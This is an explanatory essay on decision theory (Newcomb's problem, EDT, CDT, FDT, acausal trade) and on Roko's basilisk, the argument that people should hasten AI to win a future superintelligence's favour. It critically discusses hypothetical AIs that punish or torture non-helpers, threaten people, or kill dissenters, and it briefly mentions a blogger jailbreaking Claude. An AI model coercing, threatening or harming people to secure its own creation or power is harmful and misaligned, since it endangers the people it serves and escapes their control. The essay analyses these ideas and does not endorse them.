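# Should AI Development Today Be Shaped by What a Future AI Might Want?

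## Predictors, commitments and three theories of rational choice

According to the acceleration argument, people should speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI) now because a powerful future AI system will reward those who helped create it or punish those who held back. The best-known similar argument is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes the people who foresaw it but did not help create it. Proponents usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Much then depends on whether the system is aligned, meaning that its goals are the ones its makers or users intended.

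A system that does not exist yet cannot reward or harm anyone today, so it can influence people now only if they predict that it will do so later. The argument therefore depends on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and especially on a long-running dispute about how a person should choose when someone else's behaviour depends on a prediction of that choice.

The dispute is about how to calculate expected value. An act's expected value is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying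 makes passing more likely. Everyone agrees that he is wrong, and the dispute is over acts that are evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied her. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nobody can change the contents now. She knows all this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

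| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box. If she takes both, there is a 99% chance that it foresaw that and left the box empty. The expected payoffs are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

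Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By this calculation, taking one box is worth ninety times as much as taking both. But the opaque box is already full or already empty, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two boxes are worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. Nothing she does now can change *p*, so by this second calculation she should take both, whatever *p* is.

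Each calculation belongs to a general theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In symbols, an agent chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

EDT: Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, U(*o*) is the value of *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* given that the agent does *a*. Learning that she had taken one box would be excellent news, because people who take one box usually find a million in it.

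Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Its formula differs by one term:

CDT: Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that the agent imagines setting her act to *a*, updates whatever that act causes, and leaves everything else as it was. The predictor has already made its forecast, so the forecast stays fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one.

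Both rules have intuitive appeal. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that followers of CDT must accept that a rational agent sometimes picks a less desirable act over a more desirable one, which sounds odd. Defenders of CDT answer that a good decision should produce good outcomes, and that a sign of a good outcome has no value in itself.

The puzzle arises even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) worked out how reliable the predictor must be before the two theories disagree. With these payoffs, the two choices have equal expected value under EDT when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, and taking one box is better at any higher accuracy.

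### Playing against a copy

Lewis's larger point was that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, a much more familiar case. Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect, with payoffs such as these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $10, the other gets $10 | You get $0, the other gets $15 |
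| You defect | You get $15, the other gets $0 | You get $1, the other gets $1 |

Defecting pays you more whatever the other player does, yet you each get only $1 if you both defect, compared with $10 if you both cooperate. Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, with the same memories and way of reasoning, facing the same choice, and that you both know this.

A follower of CDT still defects. Her choice has no effect on her copy's, so she treats the probability *p* that the copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 10*p* dollars and defecting is worth 15*p* + (1 − *p*), or 14*p* + 1, which is larger for every *p*. Her copy also defects, and they leave with $1 each.

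A follower of EDT cooperates. Given that she cooperates, her copy almost certainly cooperates too, and she gets $10. Given that she defects, the copy defects and she gets $1.

Lewis saw that the copy serves as the predictor. One good way to forecast what somebody will do is to put a replica of him in a replica of his situation and watch. The other prisoner is such a replica, whether or not anyone uses him to make a forecast. Lewis called defecting "ratting" because he considered it rational, and he would defect however alike the two players were.

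Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third rule, a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the rule of choosing as if one were settling what one's decision procedure outputs wherever someone runs it or predicts it. In symbols:

FDT: Σ P(*o* | do(*F* = *a*)) × U(*o*)

*F* stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure, given what she knows. A follower of CDT imagines changing one physical act, while a follower of FDT imagines that the procedure had a different output and changes everything that depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048.

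A follower of FDT playing against her copy therefore considers only two possibilities. Either the procedure outputs "cooperate" in both rooms and she gets $10, or it outputs "defect" in both and she gets $1, so she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of her plays the same role as the copy. If her procedure outputs "one box", the model very probably did too. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, so she takes one.

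FDT requires an agent to consider what else would be different if a calculation had produced another result. But a calculation with a fixed input has only one possible result, so the agent must reason about something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and they call this gap the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

### Lesions and contracts

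EDT and FDT agree about both cases so far, for different reasons. The smoking lesion problem separates them. Imagine a world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion in the arteries gives people a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, lung cancer as well. People without the lesion get the disease only 1% of the time. An agent who would enjoy smoking cannot find out whether she has the lesion. By the standard version of EDT she should abstain, since smoking would be bad news about her arteries. By CDT she should smoke, because abstaining protects her from nothing. FDT agrees with CDT here: the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and does not respond to what her decision procedure outputs. (Some philosophers have refined EDT so that it permits smoking, but the same refinements make it recommend two boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

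Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between a lesion and a predictor with two hypothetical contracts. The first binds a follower of CDT to take only one box, and she can sign it before the predictor makes its forecast. She signs because doing so causes the predictor to expect one box. The second binds her not to smoke. She refuses it because signing would not change her chance of cancer.

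Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act that one might not want to carry out when the time comes. A follower of CDT can value it highly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which it is rational to train oneself beforehand to be the kind of person who takes one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the moment arrives. But a follower of CDT who meets the boxes unprepared, with the forecast already made, takes both. A follower of FDT doesn't need to precommit, because she acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. Much of the acceleration argument depends on whether an agent keeps to a plan after the plan has had its effect.

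### Where the dispute stands

CDT has the most academic defenders. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) rejects it but describes it as the modern academic standard. The best figures on opinion come from *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), which reports a 2020 survey of English-publishing philosophers. Of the 1,071 who gave a view on Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and the rest gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Support for two boxes, the answer CDT gives, was much higher among the 48 decision theorists, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The survey question was about Newcomb's problem rather than the theories themselves, so someone who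 favoured one box could follow EDT, FDT or neither.

One-boxers ask why two-boxers, if they are so clever, are not rich. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational and their box was already empty when they chose. He did not expect this to convert anyone and judged the debate a standoff. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they reason, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. A defender of CDT can grant that such people end up richer and still deny that this settles which act is rational. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on all sides claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

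In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that Newcomb's problem supports CDT but certain other examples support EDT, and concludes that a new account is needed. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. He defends taking both boxes in every version that could happen with present technology, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns, but makes an exception for a predictor that is almost never wrong. Neal argues that only an accurate simulation of a person's thoughts could predict that well. On one leading view of consciousness, he says, the simulated person would be conscious and could not tell that she was the simulation. Whoever is deciding might then be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box, so even CDT recommends taking one box. Such a simulation is not possible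 with present technology and, Neal adds, may never be possible.

### Cooperation without contact

Two copies who follow EDT or FDT each get $10, though nothing passes between their rooms. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a larger version, with a double of himself in the other half of the universe. If Leslie wants a bird killed there, he can throw a stone in the right way here, because his double will throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causation for getting things done.

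The likeness does not have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is 90% certain to make the same choice. At those odds, with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth $9 on average and defecting $2.40. Defecting becomes the better choice only when the chance of a match falls below 62.5%. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that even two different agents who never interact could cooperate if both follow EDT and each believes that they will probably reach the same decision. Followers of CDT would not, since neither decision causes the other.

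Computer programs offer a more exact version. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies a program called FairBot, which inspects its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots on separate computers cooperate, even if one can search for longer proofs than the other. In purely causal terms, each could gain by printing "defect" at the last moment, because the other would not notice. But no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it.

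Acausal trade extends this to parties who want different things. They cannot affect each other, but they cooperate by predicting each other's choices and conditioning their own on them. Suppose Ann can do Bob a favour that costs her $1 and is worth $10 to him, Bob can do the same for her, and neither will ever hear from the other. If Ann follows CDT, she counts the favour as a loss of $1. If she follows EDT, she asks how much more probable Bob's favour is if she does hers. If the difference is *d*, she expects to gain 10*d* − 1 dollars, so the trade is worth making when *d* is greater than 0.1. If she follows FDT, she can do the same calculation, but she counts only the part of *d* that comes from Bob's predicting her or reasoning as she does.

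Ann may also doubt whether Bob exists. If she thinks the probability is one half, the link between their choices if he exists has to be twice as strong to justify the same dollar. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a toy model by Stuart Armstrong in which players have different goals and are uncertain who else exists. The gains from trade in this model depend on what the players believe. Threats could in principle work the same way, with a foreseen punishment in place of the favour.

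All of this requires the parties to know a lot about each other. FairBot can read its opponent's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which analyses programs of this kind, cautions that people's ability to read one another bears "only the slightest analogy" to that artificial setting.

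## The argument for speeding up AI to win its favour

People who make the acceleration argument usually leave some of its steps unstated. The full argument has six premises and a conclusion, and each raises a separate question.

| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligence will probably exist, and it will be able to benefit or harm people who are alive today. | Will anyone build such a system, and how soon? |
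| 2. It will know who helped to create it and who held back. | How much could it find out about what people did? |
| 3. It will prefer to have existed sooner. | What would the system value? |
| 4. It will therefore reward those who helped or punish those who held back. | Would a system that already exists have any reason to pay? |
| 5. People today can predict this well enough to act on it. | Can people know enough about the system for its promise to bind them? |
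| 6. Helping costs little compared with what the system could give or take away. | What does one contribution change, and what does speed cost? |
| Conclusion: people should help now. | If the system relies on threats, would a policy of refusing them stop it from making them? |

Someone can accept the first premise and still reject the argument. Yudkowsky, for example, has long written about how to control AI systems that surpass humans, but he thinks Roko's basilisk does not work.

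The second premise is fairly plausible because ordinary records show where people worked, what they gave money to and what they published about AI. In *Basilisk-lite*, the blogger datawitch (2026) describes an archive of old conversations with AI models that the blogger's AI agents now search every day. Records are less help with people who die before the system exists. In some versions of the argument, the system builds simulated copies of these people and rewards or punishes the copies. A critical wiki article, *Roko's basilisk*, objects that an accurate copy would need an enormous amount of data that no longer exists. It adds that the threat has no force for anyone who doesn't regard the copy's suffering as their own.

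The third premise can be true whether the system is benevolent or selfish. More than 150,000 people die every day, so a benevolent superintelligence might save many lives by arriving a day earlier. A system with some other goal would have an extra day to pursue it.

The fourth premise raises a problem in decision theory. By the time the system can reward anyone, people have already helped or not. A defender of the argument has to say that the system would reward those who helped anyway, perhaps because it follows something like FDT and people predicted what it would do.

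A defender does not need any of this to be certain, because the stakes are so large. Suppose a woman is thinking of giving $1,000 to a company that builds advanced AI. She values the difference between being in the system's favour and out of it at $10 million. The gift is worth making if its chance of winning her that favour is better than $1,000 ÷ $10,000,000, or one in 10,000. It can pass that test even if she is very sceptical. If she gives the first premise a one in five chance, and each of the next four a one in five chance assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability of all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,100. The gift then has an expected value of $3,200.

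If the stakes are endless bliss or endless torture, a far smaller probability is enough, which is why critics compare the argument to Pascal's wager. The calculation also leaves out any system that would reward her for doing the opposite, and any harm her $1,000 does to other people.

### Roko's version

The best-known statement of the idea reached a different conclusion. On 23 July 2010 Roko Mijic, writing as Roko, published a post on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded. He imagined that AI development goes well and a benevolent superintelligence takes charge. He then raised the "ominous possibility" that this system might have precommitted to punish people who had wanted it to exist and knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give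 more, which would make the good outcome more likely.

Roko had in mind a superintelligence that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", a goal Yudkowsky had proposed. The phrase means roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. For example, if a man reaches for a glass of poison because he thinks it is water, his extrapolated volition is to leave it alone. "Coherent" refers to the parts on which different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted to give an AI human goals without making today's moral mistakes permanent.

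Roko used utilitarian reasoning, which adds up benefits and harms across everyone, to explain why a system with such a goal would torture people. If the fear of punishment brings in enough money to save a great many lives, that benefit might outweigh the suffering of a few reluctant donors. Roko called this unjust, but thought a utilitarian system would commit this sort of injustice. Yudkowsky replied that threats and torture are contrary to common human values, so a system that used them would not be following humanity's extrapolated volition.

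LessWrong's page on the episode explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, a program that will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. She has read the program, so she knows in advance how Bob will behave. If she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money. The threat fails if Bob follows causal decision theory, because Alice would see from his code that he would not waste resources punishing a choice she had already made.

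Because Alice needs to have read the code, Roko inferred that the AI would mainly punish people who had thought about the argument, since they had the best chance of predicting what it would do. In his scenario, people who had ignored the subject would enjoy a world of plenty, while perhaps the less generous half of the donors would suffer. Giving more out of fear would not make donors as a group any safer, because an AI has more reason to make a threat if it works.

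Roko also suggested a cheap way to satisfy the system. A donor could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away the winnings. Under the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality constantly splits into branches in which different things happen, so some version of the donor would win and hand over a fortune. Roko answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing this.

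The lottery ticket was Roko's advice for individual donors. He advised the AI's designers to choose a different goal that could not lead it to punish people who were trying to reduce existential risks. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, quotes a reader's comment that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the Singularity Institute, the organisation that hoped to build the system, than to increase donations. Roko agreed and wrote that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

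Many later accounts nevertheless reported that Roko wanted people to serve or pay for the AI. Bensinger traces the mistake to confusing a conditional with an argument. The conditional "If we build this system, it will punish people who do not help" can be used to argue either for helping or for not building the system, and Roko concluded that we should not build it. Bensinger also complains that sites describing the basilisk as a fundraising argument never gave an example of anyone using it that way.

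The retellings also changed what the system punishes people for. In Roko's post the offence was failing to give enough to reduce existential risk, while in most later versions it is failing to help create the AI. In 2010 these were nearly the same thing to the Singularity Institute, which hoped to make the world safe by building a benevolent superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one. They are different for someone who thinks slowing AI down is the best way to reduce existential risk. The system Roko described might have no reason to punish her, and might even disapprove of people who had rushed.

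### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in capital letters, deleted the post and its comments within about four hours, and banned the subject from the site. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said at the time that he did not want other readers to have them. He also said he feared that thinking about such threats in enough detail might give a future AI a motive to carry them out, although he doubted that anyone knew the necessary detail. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's scenario, but had worried that some variant of it might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it.

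The ban lasted about five years. Bensinger announced in October 2015 that it was no longer in force. By then the ban had made the idea famous. In 2011 a reader named the idea "Roko's basilisk", after a science fiction story by David Langford in which an image called a basilisk harms anyone who looks at it. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

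Because LessWrong's founder had tried so hard to suppress the argument, many outsiders concluded that the site's users believed it. LessWrong, which was embarrassed by the episode, says that most of those who commented rejected the argument at once, and that the outside reports had no evidence of widespread belief apart from the ban itself. *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account, says that some users took the idea very seriously and suffered real distress. Neither account says how many users did, and both could be true if a small number were frightened and most readers were unconvinced.

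A few months later, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas, and put the probability of the harm he feared at about one in 500.

### Rewards in place of punishments

The argument does not need threats. A reader of LessWrong's page asked about an AI that helps anyone who tried to bring it into existence and does nothing to anyone else. Such an AI would give people a reason to help create it, and would leave those who ignored it no worse off than if it had made no promise.

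The version that promises rewards is more attractive morally, and Yudkowsky's advice to refuse blackmail does not apply to it, since he recommended accepting trades that benefit both sides. Its weakness is that the system would owe a reward to everyone the promise persuaded, whereas it never has to carry out a threat that everyone obeys. The more people the promise persuades, the more resources the system would save by breaking it, although a superintelligence that controlled vast resources might find even generous rewards trivial to provide.

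The argument also leaves open how much help would earn a reward. In the comments on Bensinger's post, someone joked that Roko had got a bad deal and should have held out for a vast reward in return for a small, half-hearted effort. If the system wants help and can give almost any reward for it, the argument doesn't establish why a person would need to give all their spare income rather than an afternoon's work.

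A second reader of LessWrong's page combined the two versions in a "grey" AI that rewards the people who built it and tortures those who imagined it but did nothing. This widens the difference between what happens to people who help and people who don't. But a person who hopes for the reward would also be working to create something that tortures others.

### A system within our lifetime

The argument is much less strange if the system arrives while the people it cares about are still alive, because it can look them up instead of simulating copies of them.

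The physicist Garrett Lisi, in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, expects AI systems that run companies to behave tolerably well because they must obey the law and satisfy customers. He worries more about governments, which make their own laws and have often tortured people when they thought their own survival was at stake. He imagines a lawless superintelligence that heads a state and wants to have existed as early as possible, for competitive advantage. It promises brutal punishment for anyone who foresaw it and did not work to create it. Lisi calls this "unlikely but terrifying", and says that people who advise caution or try to align AI are putting themselves at risk. His last line suggests that the machines may be good to those who work on AI. The title is a joke and the tone is hard to read, but the essay comes much closer than Roko's post to recommending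 haste out of self-interest.

Lisi compares a future AI to dictatorships, which are rarely kind to people who tried to prevent them. But a dictator usually jails old opponents because they may try again and because their punishment warns others. In 2019, a reader of LessWrong's page made a similar case, arguing that if self-driving cars could save more than 600,000 lives a year and some people opposed them, a ruthlessly utilitarian AI might kill 100,000 dissenters a year if that were necessary to save the rest. Both cases give people a reason not to obstruct a powerful system that already exists, but much less reason to hurry one into existence, since someone who had done nothing either way would pose no threat to it.

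A 2026 forum post, which the moderators rejected, kept the ordinary version of the argument and tried to organise people around it. Its writer expected AI systems within our lifetime to sort people as useful, neutral or harmful, and wanted to be in the first group. The post proposed a society whose members would show their support early and discuss what helping might mean, such as offering AI systems somewhere to store their memories. The writer was half joking, and admitted to fearing retaliation as well as hoping for a reward. This version needs very little decision theory, because the system could still want things from its supporters after it arrives. But it is closer to advice about being on good terms with whoever is in power than to a case for speeding up AI, because a helper could follow it after the system appeared.

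datawitch has heard from a few people who avoid AI because they fear that future models will judge how they treated present ones, including any verbal abuse or editing of memories. This is almost the reverse of the usual conclusion drawn from Roko's basilisk, since their fear leads them to have less to do with AI.

The blogger datawitch considers the fear "massively overstated" and has some personal evidence. datawitch used to curse at Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to use jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Later versions of Claude have read the transcripts. One, Mythos, always called the jailbreaks a real wrong but was more relaxed about the insults, because the earlier models had recognised that their user was under stress. This is reassuring about Claude as it is now, but what a model says to a user who is on friendly terms with it is weak evidence of what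 a much more powerful system would do.

### Who acts on such reasoning

The most troubling known case is Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a small fringe group called the Zizians. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. She had written on her blog that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. In Roko's scenario, a benevolent system punishes people for doing too little to prevent disaster. LaSota followed the same style of reasoning but feared that hostile systems would punish her for trying to prevent it. Her blog is evidence of what she feared, but it isn't enough to show why she or anyone around her later acted as they did.

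Milder forms of the worry are common enough to appear in surveys. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom, and TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported the results. About half the respondents used AI, and 67% of those users in the US and 71% in the UK said they were polite to it. Most of the polite Americans said that saying please and thank you was just nice, but 18% (17% in the UK) were polite in case of an AI uprising.

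TechRadar's figures imply that about 6% of everyone in its survey, or roughly 60 people, are polite to AI for fear of an uprising. TechRadar reports this as 12% of respondents, but 12% is the share of AI users (18% of 67%). Some of the 60 may have been joking.

A larger share of people expect some kind of judgement. Talker Research surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2024, and 39% thought that our past behaviour towards AI would one day be "taken into account somehow". That could mean anything from a chatbot remembering a rude customer to a machine taking revenge. The respondents had signed up for online surveys in return for small rewards, and the company did not weight the results to match the population, so the true figure for Americans could be quite different. People who expect to be judged also don't necessarily act on that expectation. When the company asked polite users why they were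 polite, the most common answer, from 68%, was that it was just their way.

Thanking a chatbot takes almost no effort and does not bring a superintelligence any closer. The acceleration argument recommends taking a job in AI or giving money to an AI company in the hope of being rewarded later, and neither survey reported whether anyone had done so.

The polite users who want to be spared in an uprising are being prudent, while others may be polite because they think an AI's preferences matter for its own sake. Either reason can apply without the other. Mistreating an AI that could suffer but would never have any power might be wrong, even though nobody would have a selfish reason to treat it well. People might also have good reason to please a powerful AI that had no feelings, without owing it anything. The moral claim can also support speeding up AI, even if no AI ever repays the people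 who build it. Some utilitarians argue that a civilisation of happy AIs could be worth as much as a human one, even if it replaced us. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that people at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to achieve it.

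## Whether a system that already exists would have reason to pay

The fourth premise of the acceleration argument depends on follow-through, which means delivering a promised reward or threatened punishment after the conduct it was meant to influence is over. Rewarding the people who helped create the system would take resources that the system could use for its other goals, and would not change when it was created.

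### A game in two stages

Suppose a woman decides whether to help create the system. The system later learns what she did and decides how to treat her. If she helps, she loses 1 unit of whatever she cares about, and a reward would give her 10. The system gains 5 units from her help because it is built sooner, and it loses 2 if it rewards her. In the version with a threat, the system also loses 2 if it punishes her, and the punishment does her 10 units of harm.

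| Version | She | The system | Her payoff | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | helps | pays | 9 | 3 |
| Reward | helps | does not pay | −1 | 5 |
| Reward | holds back | has nothing to decide | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | helps | has nothing to decide | −1 | 5 |
| Threat | holds back | punishes | −10 | −2 |
| Threat | holds back | does not punish | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such games backwards from the last move. If she has helped, the system gets 3 by paying and 5 by not paying, so it doesn't pay. She can work this out in advance, so she expects −1 from helping and 0 from holding back. She holds back and they both get 0, though both would have preferred the first row of the table. The threat fails in the same way. Once she has held back, punishing her would only leave the system 2 worse off, so she can expect it to leave her alone.

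Even if rewarding her left the system only a thousandth of a unit worse off, it would still do slightly better by not rewarding her. But almost any other motive, such as a little gratitude or ordinary goodwill, could outweigh so small a loss. Goodwill does little to support the acceleration argument, though, since a kind system would probably also be kind to people who had not helped.

### Promises that are costly to keep

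Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. The best-known example is a hitchhiker invented by Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift to the city, on condition that she withdraws $1,000 there and hands it over. The driver cannot enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe in the city, paying gains her nothing. If she knows that she will refuse, she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. Her expected results are:

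If she would refuse: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000

If she would pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990

People who would refuse to pay save $1,000 if they reach the city, but they rarely reach it.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner confirms your intention, you receive the money in the morning and are then free to change your mind. The contract rules out tricks such as hypnosis or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. The money gives you a strong reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that you probably can't form the intention, because it has to rest on reasons for the act itself.

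A superintelligence would be in a worse position than the person in this puzzle, who can form an intention at midnight, before the money is awarded. People decide whether to help a superintelligence before it exists, so it can't form an intention before they decide. When it comes into existence, its position is like the person's on the afternoon of the second day, when the money is either already in the bank or not.

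The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka, and in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) called it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". His main example, adapted from David Hume, is about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer with the earlier crop wants help and would gladly promise to return it. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, he doesn't care about his neighbour, and he is a poor liar. If he always does what is best for himself from that moment on, he will not return the help. His neighbour knows this, so they harvest alone and both do worse. Gauthier argued that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best overall, counting the benefits of being able to make sincere promises.

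Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment is whether keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. In the two-stage game, a system that promised a reward and gave it would end up with 3, compared with 0 if it had promised nothing, so it would have reason to give the reward. A system that carried out a failed threat would end up with −2, compared with 0 if it had made no threat, so it would have no reason to punish. Gauthier made an exception for threats that are part of a wider policy. For example, a firm might retaliate at a loss against a competitor that cuts its prices, because the policy of retaliating is profitable overall.

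Gauthier was defending commitments that people have actually made, such as the farmer's promise, so his argument supports the reward version of the acceleration argument less than it seems to. The future system would have promised nobody anything. It would only find out that some people had guessed it would reward them.

Whether a disposition is useful to have is also a separate question from whether it is rational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) attacked an earlier view of Gauthier's with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One makes a habit of threatening to set off a bomb, so the other protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it is rational for the second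 to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted this at first but later revised his view. The story makes it harder to argue that a system should pay merely because it would have been useful to be the sort of system that pays.

Economists call the same difficulty time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the outset is one the planner will later want to abandon. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* using two periods. In the first, people make a decision that depends partly on the policy they expect from the government in the second. By the second period, they have already made that decision, so a government that picks the best policy for the moment ignores how expecting that policy influenced them. The best original plan would have taken that influence into account.

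Their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, it is best to protect them with dams. The government would like people to believe that it will not build dams. People know that it will, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Inflation can work similarly. If unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expect, a government is always tempted to surprise them. People learn to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no lower unemployment.

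The government in these examples wants exactly what is best for society, but it still cannot convince people that it will follow a plan it will later have reason to drop. A perfectly benevolent superintelligence could therefore have the same problem. Kydland and Prescott also point out that people need only some idea of how the government will choose, not an exact prediction of its policy. Similarly, someone who knows very little about a future system could reasonably guess that it will do whatever is best by its own standards when the time comes.

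Patents show how governments deal with the problem. Once an inventor has created a new product, society would gain most by letting everyone make it. Governments protect patents anyway because they want people to keep inventing things. That reason doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because it needs to be invented only once.

### What a follower of each theory would do

A system that follows causal decision theory (CDT) does not pay, since paying has no good effects. But CDT does give an agent reason to bind itself before future dilemmas. A new superintelligence might therefore start keeping its promises scrupulously on its first day, because its reliability would affect how others treated it from then on. That would not help the people who built it, since they made their predictions before that day.

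EDT looks more promising, because its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem. But they do so because the box is opaque, and taking only that box is good news about what is inside. The system already knows when it came into existence, and it has records of who helped. For any helper in those records,

P(she helped | the system pays, the records) = P(she helped | it does not pay, the records) = 1

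By paying her, the system learns nothing new about the past, only that it will be 2 units poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. A follower of EDT who sees the million takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so the follower will almost never see a million. If she could, she would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what was in the box. A superintelligence would similarly need something to keep it from knowing when it was created.

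An updateless agent doesn't need a blindfold. It chooses the policy that would have been best before it learned the facts, and sticks to it afterwards. A policy is a rule for what to do in response to each thing the agent might observe. Under the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, agents choose policies this way. They pay the driver, and they leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million. A system that reasoned like this could reward its helpers even though it had nothing left to gain.

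It would not always do so. Let *h*₁ be the chance that the woman in the two-stage game helps if the system's policy is to pay, and *h*₀ the chance that she helps if its policy is not to pay. The two policies are worth:

Pay: (5 − 2) × *h*₁ = 3*h*₁

Do not pay: 5*h*₀

Promising a reward is the better policy only if 3*h*₁ is greater than 5*h*₀, where *h*₁ is the chance that she helps with the promise and *h*₀ is the chance that she helps without it. If she would never help without a reward, any chance of persuading her makes the promise worthwhile. If there is already a 50% chance that she will help, the promise has to raise this above 83%. If the chance is 60% or more, no promise is worth making. Many people work on AI because they enjoy it or because it pays well, and a system with these payoffs would lose by rewarding people who would have done the work anyway. If people cannot predict the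 system's decision, even an updateless system keeps its 2 units instead of rewarding them.

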